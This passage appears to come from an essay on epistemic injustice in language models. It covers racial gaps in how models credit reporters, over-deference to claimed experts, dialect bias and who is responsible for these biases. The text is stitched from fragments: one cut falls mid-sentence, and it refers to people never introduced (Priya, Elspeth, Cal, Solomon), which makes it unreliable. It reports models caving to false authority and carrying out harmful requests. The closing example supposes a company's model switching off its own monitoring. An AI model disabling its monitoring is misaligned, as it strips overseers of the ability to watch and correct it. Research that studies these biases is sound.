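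The game differs from ordinary conversation in ways that limit these results. Real users are seldom labelled by race, and they don't ask a chatbot to rate their honesty numerically. The reporter also spoke hesitantly, adding "for what it's worth", which may have made the models more likely to dismiss the report. The prompt defined 50% as "no information". Without that definition, declines became rarer but the gap remained, at 27% against 3%. The largest of ten gaps is probably partly due to chance, but Luna at high effort showed a similar one in the longer game, where it declined black pupils in 55% of sessions and white pupils in 20%.

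The remedy works only if someone reveals the truth after every report. That is possible for claims about a diagnosis or a software bug, but not for warnings of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Too much credit for claimed experts

Models can also give a speaker too much credit, and several teams tested this in 2026 by attributing the same answer to people of different standing. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 medical questions and told them which answer a clinician had chosen. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the clinician's answer in 3.5% of disagreements with a medical student and 14.4% of disagreements with a specialist. A student's correct answer left the model 4.2 points less accurate than no advice, so some speakers got too little credit while others got too much.

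Other experiments found larger effects. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested eleven models on mathematics, law and medicine. One version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of a set of medical questions correctly on its own. A wrong suggestion from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, while one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36 and made the model more confident. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five models. When users challenged a correct medical answer with a false claim, the odds that the model gave in were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for laypeople, though the rates were fairly low, at 9% and 5%.

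Wording explains some of these differences. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then told them that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a wrong diagnosis. Every model was less accurate when the wrong diagnosis came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours, by 5 to 38 percentage points. But when the researchers tested GPT-5-mini with identical wording and changed only the source, the gap was 7 points, about half that model's gap in the main experiment.

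Deferring to a specialist is often sensible, so these experiments don't all show a credibility excess. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models how up to nine experts, friends or other language models had answered a yes-or-no question. On one set of questions, the models followed nine wrong experts 37% of the time and nine wrong language models 16% of the time. This was poor calibration for the test, because the researchers had made every group right exactly half the time, so the labels carried no information. But the models had no information about this design, and nine real experts who agree are usually worth listening to, so the models' treatment of the experts may still have been reasonable on the evidence they had.

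The case for a credibility excess is stronger when a label alone overturns something the model knows. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. Anyone can type the word "verified", so it is very weak evidence that somebody has checked the answer.

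Kumar and Chopra also examined the internal activity of some of the models and found one pattern linked to deferring to sources and another linked to agreeing with users. In three models, removing the first pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the second reduced it by 11 at most. So a developer who trains a model not to flatter its users can't assume that it will also reject false claims in a document.

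In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims about invented people and places. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, but simply repeating the less trusted source's claim could reverse the preference. Like agreement inside Priya's movement, repetition adds little evidence if the claims have a common source.

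### Dialect and background

Earlier research studied how models treat the person asking a question rather than the person vouching for an answer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises two influential results. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short user biographies before test questions and found that three models, including GPT-4, answered less accurately for users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models said favourable things about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers of African American English harshly when only the dialect indicated race.

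Newer models still show the second pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 35 short texts in both standard American and African American English and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 were less likely to call the African American version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and less likely to say an educated person wrote it, by 69 points. Yet when Törnberg changed only the name in a biography, all 19 rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than those with white names. Developers may have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. If so, an audit that relies on names would miss a model's bias against how people write.

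Haq and Saldías found a different contrast in two smaller models, which refused more often when users said they were Black but almost never when the request was in dialect. The replies to dialect were also more negative about sensitive subjects. The researchers wrote the dialect themselves, in a single sentence of instructions, so real speakers might get different results.

None of these studies measured how much a model believed the person. A model could rate a writer as uneducated and still accept her account of what she saw. Researchers could measure belief by having the reporter in the urn game announce the chip in different dialects, with no description of the reporter.

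### Who answers for a model

*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) points to a gap in responsibility. People use a model's outputs as reasons in their arguments, but they can't hold the model to account for them. Elspeth can complain to Cal when Cal discounts her word, but a reporter whom Luna ignores has to complain to a person or an organisation instead.

The developer is the most obvious candidate. It chose the training that taught the model to avoid judging people by race, and it can test the model by giving it the same report hundreds of times in an afternoon with one word changed. Such tests can find small biases that a human hearer would hardly notice in himself, so the developer's ignorance is harder to excuse. A developer that had never heard of the problem might have made an honest mistake, but one that has seen results like Luna's and changes nothing is more like Solomon after he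 has studied beside able women.

An organisation that uses the model has different responsibilities. It decides whether the model sees names and descriptions, whether anyone reads the messages the model sets aside, and whether anyone ever checks the model's judgments against what turned out to be true. A committee that invites confidential reports owes the people who send them a fair hearing, and it can't hand that duty to a model it hasn't tested.

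People can also fail speakers by trusting a machine too much. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, argue that when an algorithm is involved, a person's credibility deficit comes with a credibility excess for the algorithm. They mention a prisoner who was wrongly denied parole because of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people will reoffend. He gave the officials evidence for his case but stayed in prison. Whatever the program's responsibility, those officials could have listened to him.

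### What to do with a stated identity or credential

A fair model should give weight to a speaker's stated identity only when it bears on the speaker's access to the facts. Being black or white doesn't affect how well someone can see the colour of a chip, so the model should use the report and ignore the speaker's race. A nurse's job, however, is relevant to what she says about her own ward. Developers can test for this by removing or swapping the stated identity and checking whether the model's answer changes, as long as they count every refusal to answer as giving the report no weight.

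When a user states a credential, the model must also allow for the chance that she doesn't have it. Suppose two-thirds of the users who say they are physicians really are, and that physicians are right about some question 90% of the time and everyone else 60%. The model should then put the chance that such a user is right at 80%, and raise it to 90% if it can confirm that she is a physician. Her credential should matter less once the model can check her reasons.

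Models are not yet good at checking reasons. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 1.2% of the time in response to a bare assertion, 3.8% in response to a senior title, and 31% in response to a plausible but invented medical argument. Valid arguments corrected 94% of its mistakes, so training a model to ignore arguments would be a bad solution. Trusting a claimed track record is no safer than trusting a claimed title. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a physician's answer 17% of the time when told she had been right in nine cases out of nine, and 5% of the time when told six out of nine, although it had seen none of those cases.

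A model can still keep what it believes separate from what it does. *Beyond Belief* reports that models carried out harmful requests 15 percentage points more often, on average, when they did not first have to rate the credibility of the notice behind the request. Suppose Lena writes to the committee that her company's model switched off its own monitoring. A sorting model that can't verify her job should pass the message to a person rather than discard it, note that nobody has confirmed where she works, and list the logs that would show whether she is right. It shouldn't treat her claim as established just because she says she is an engineer.
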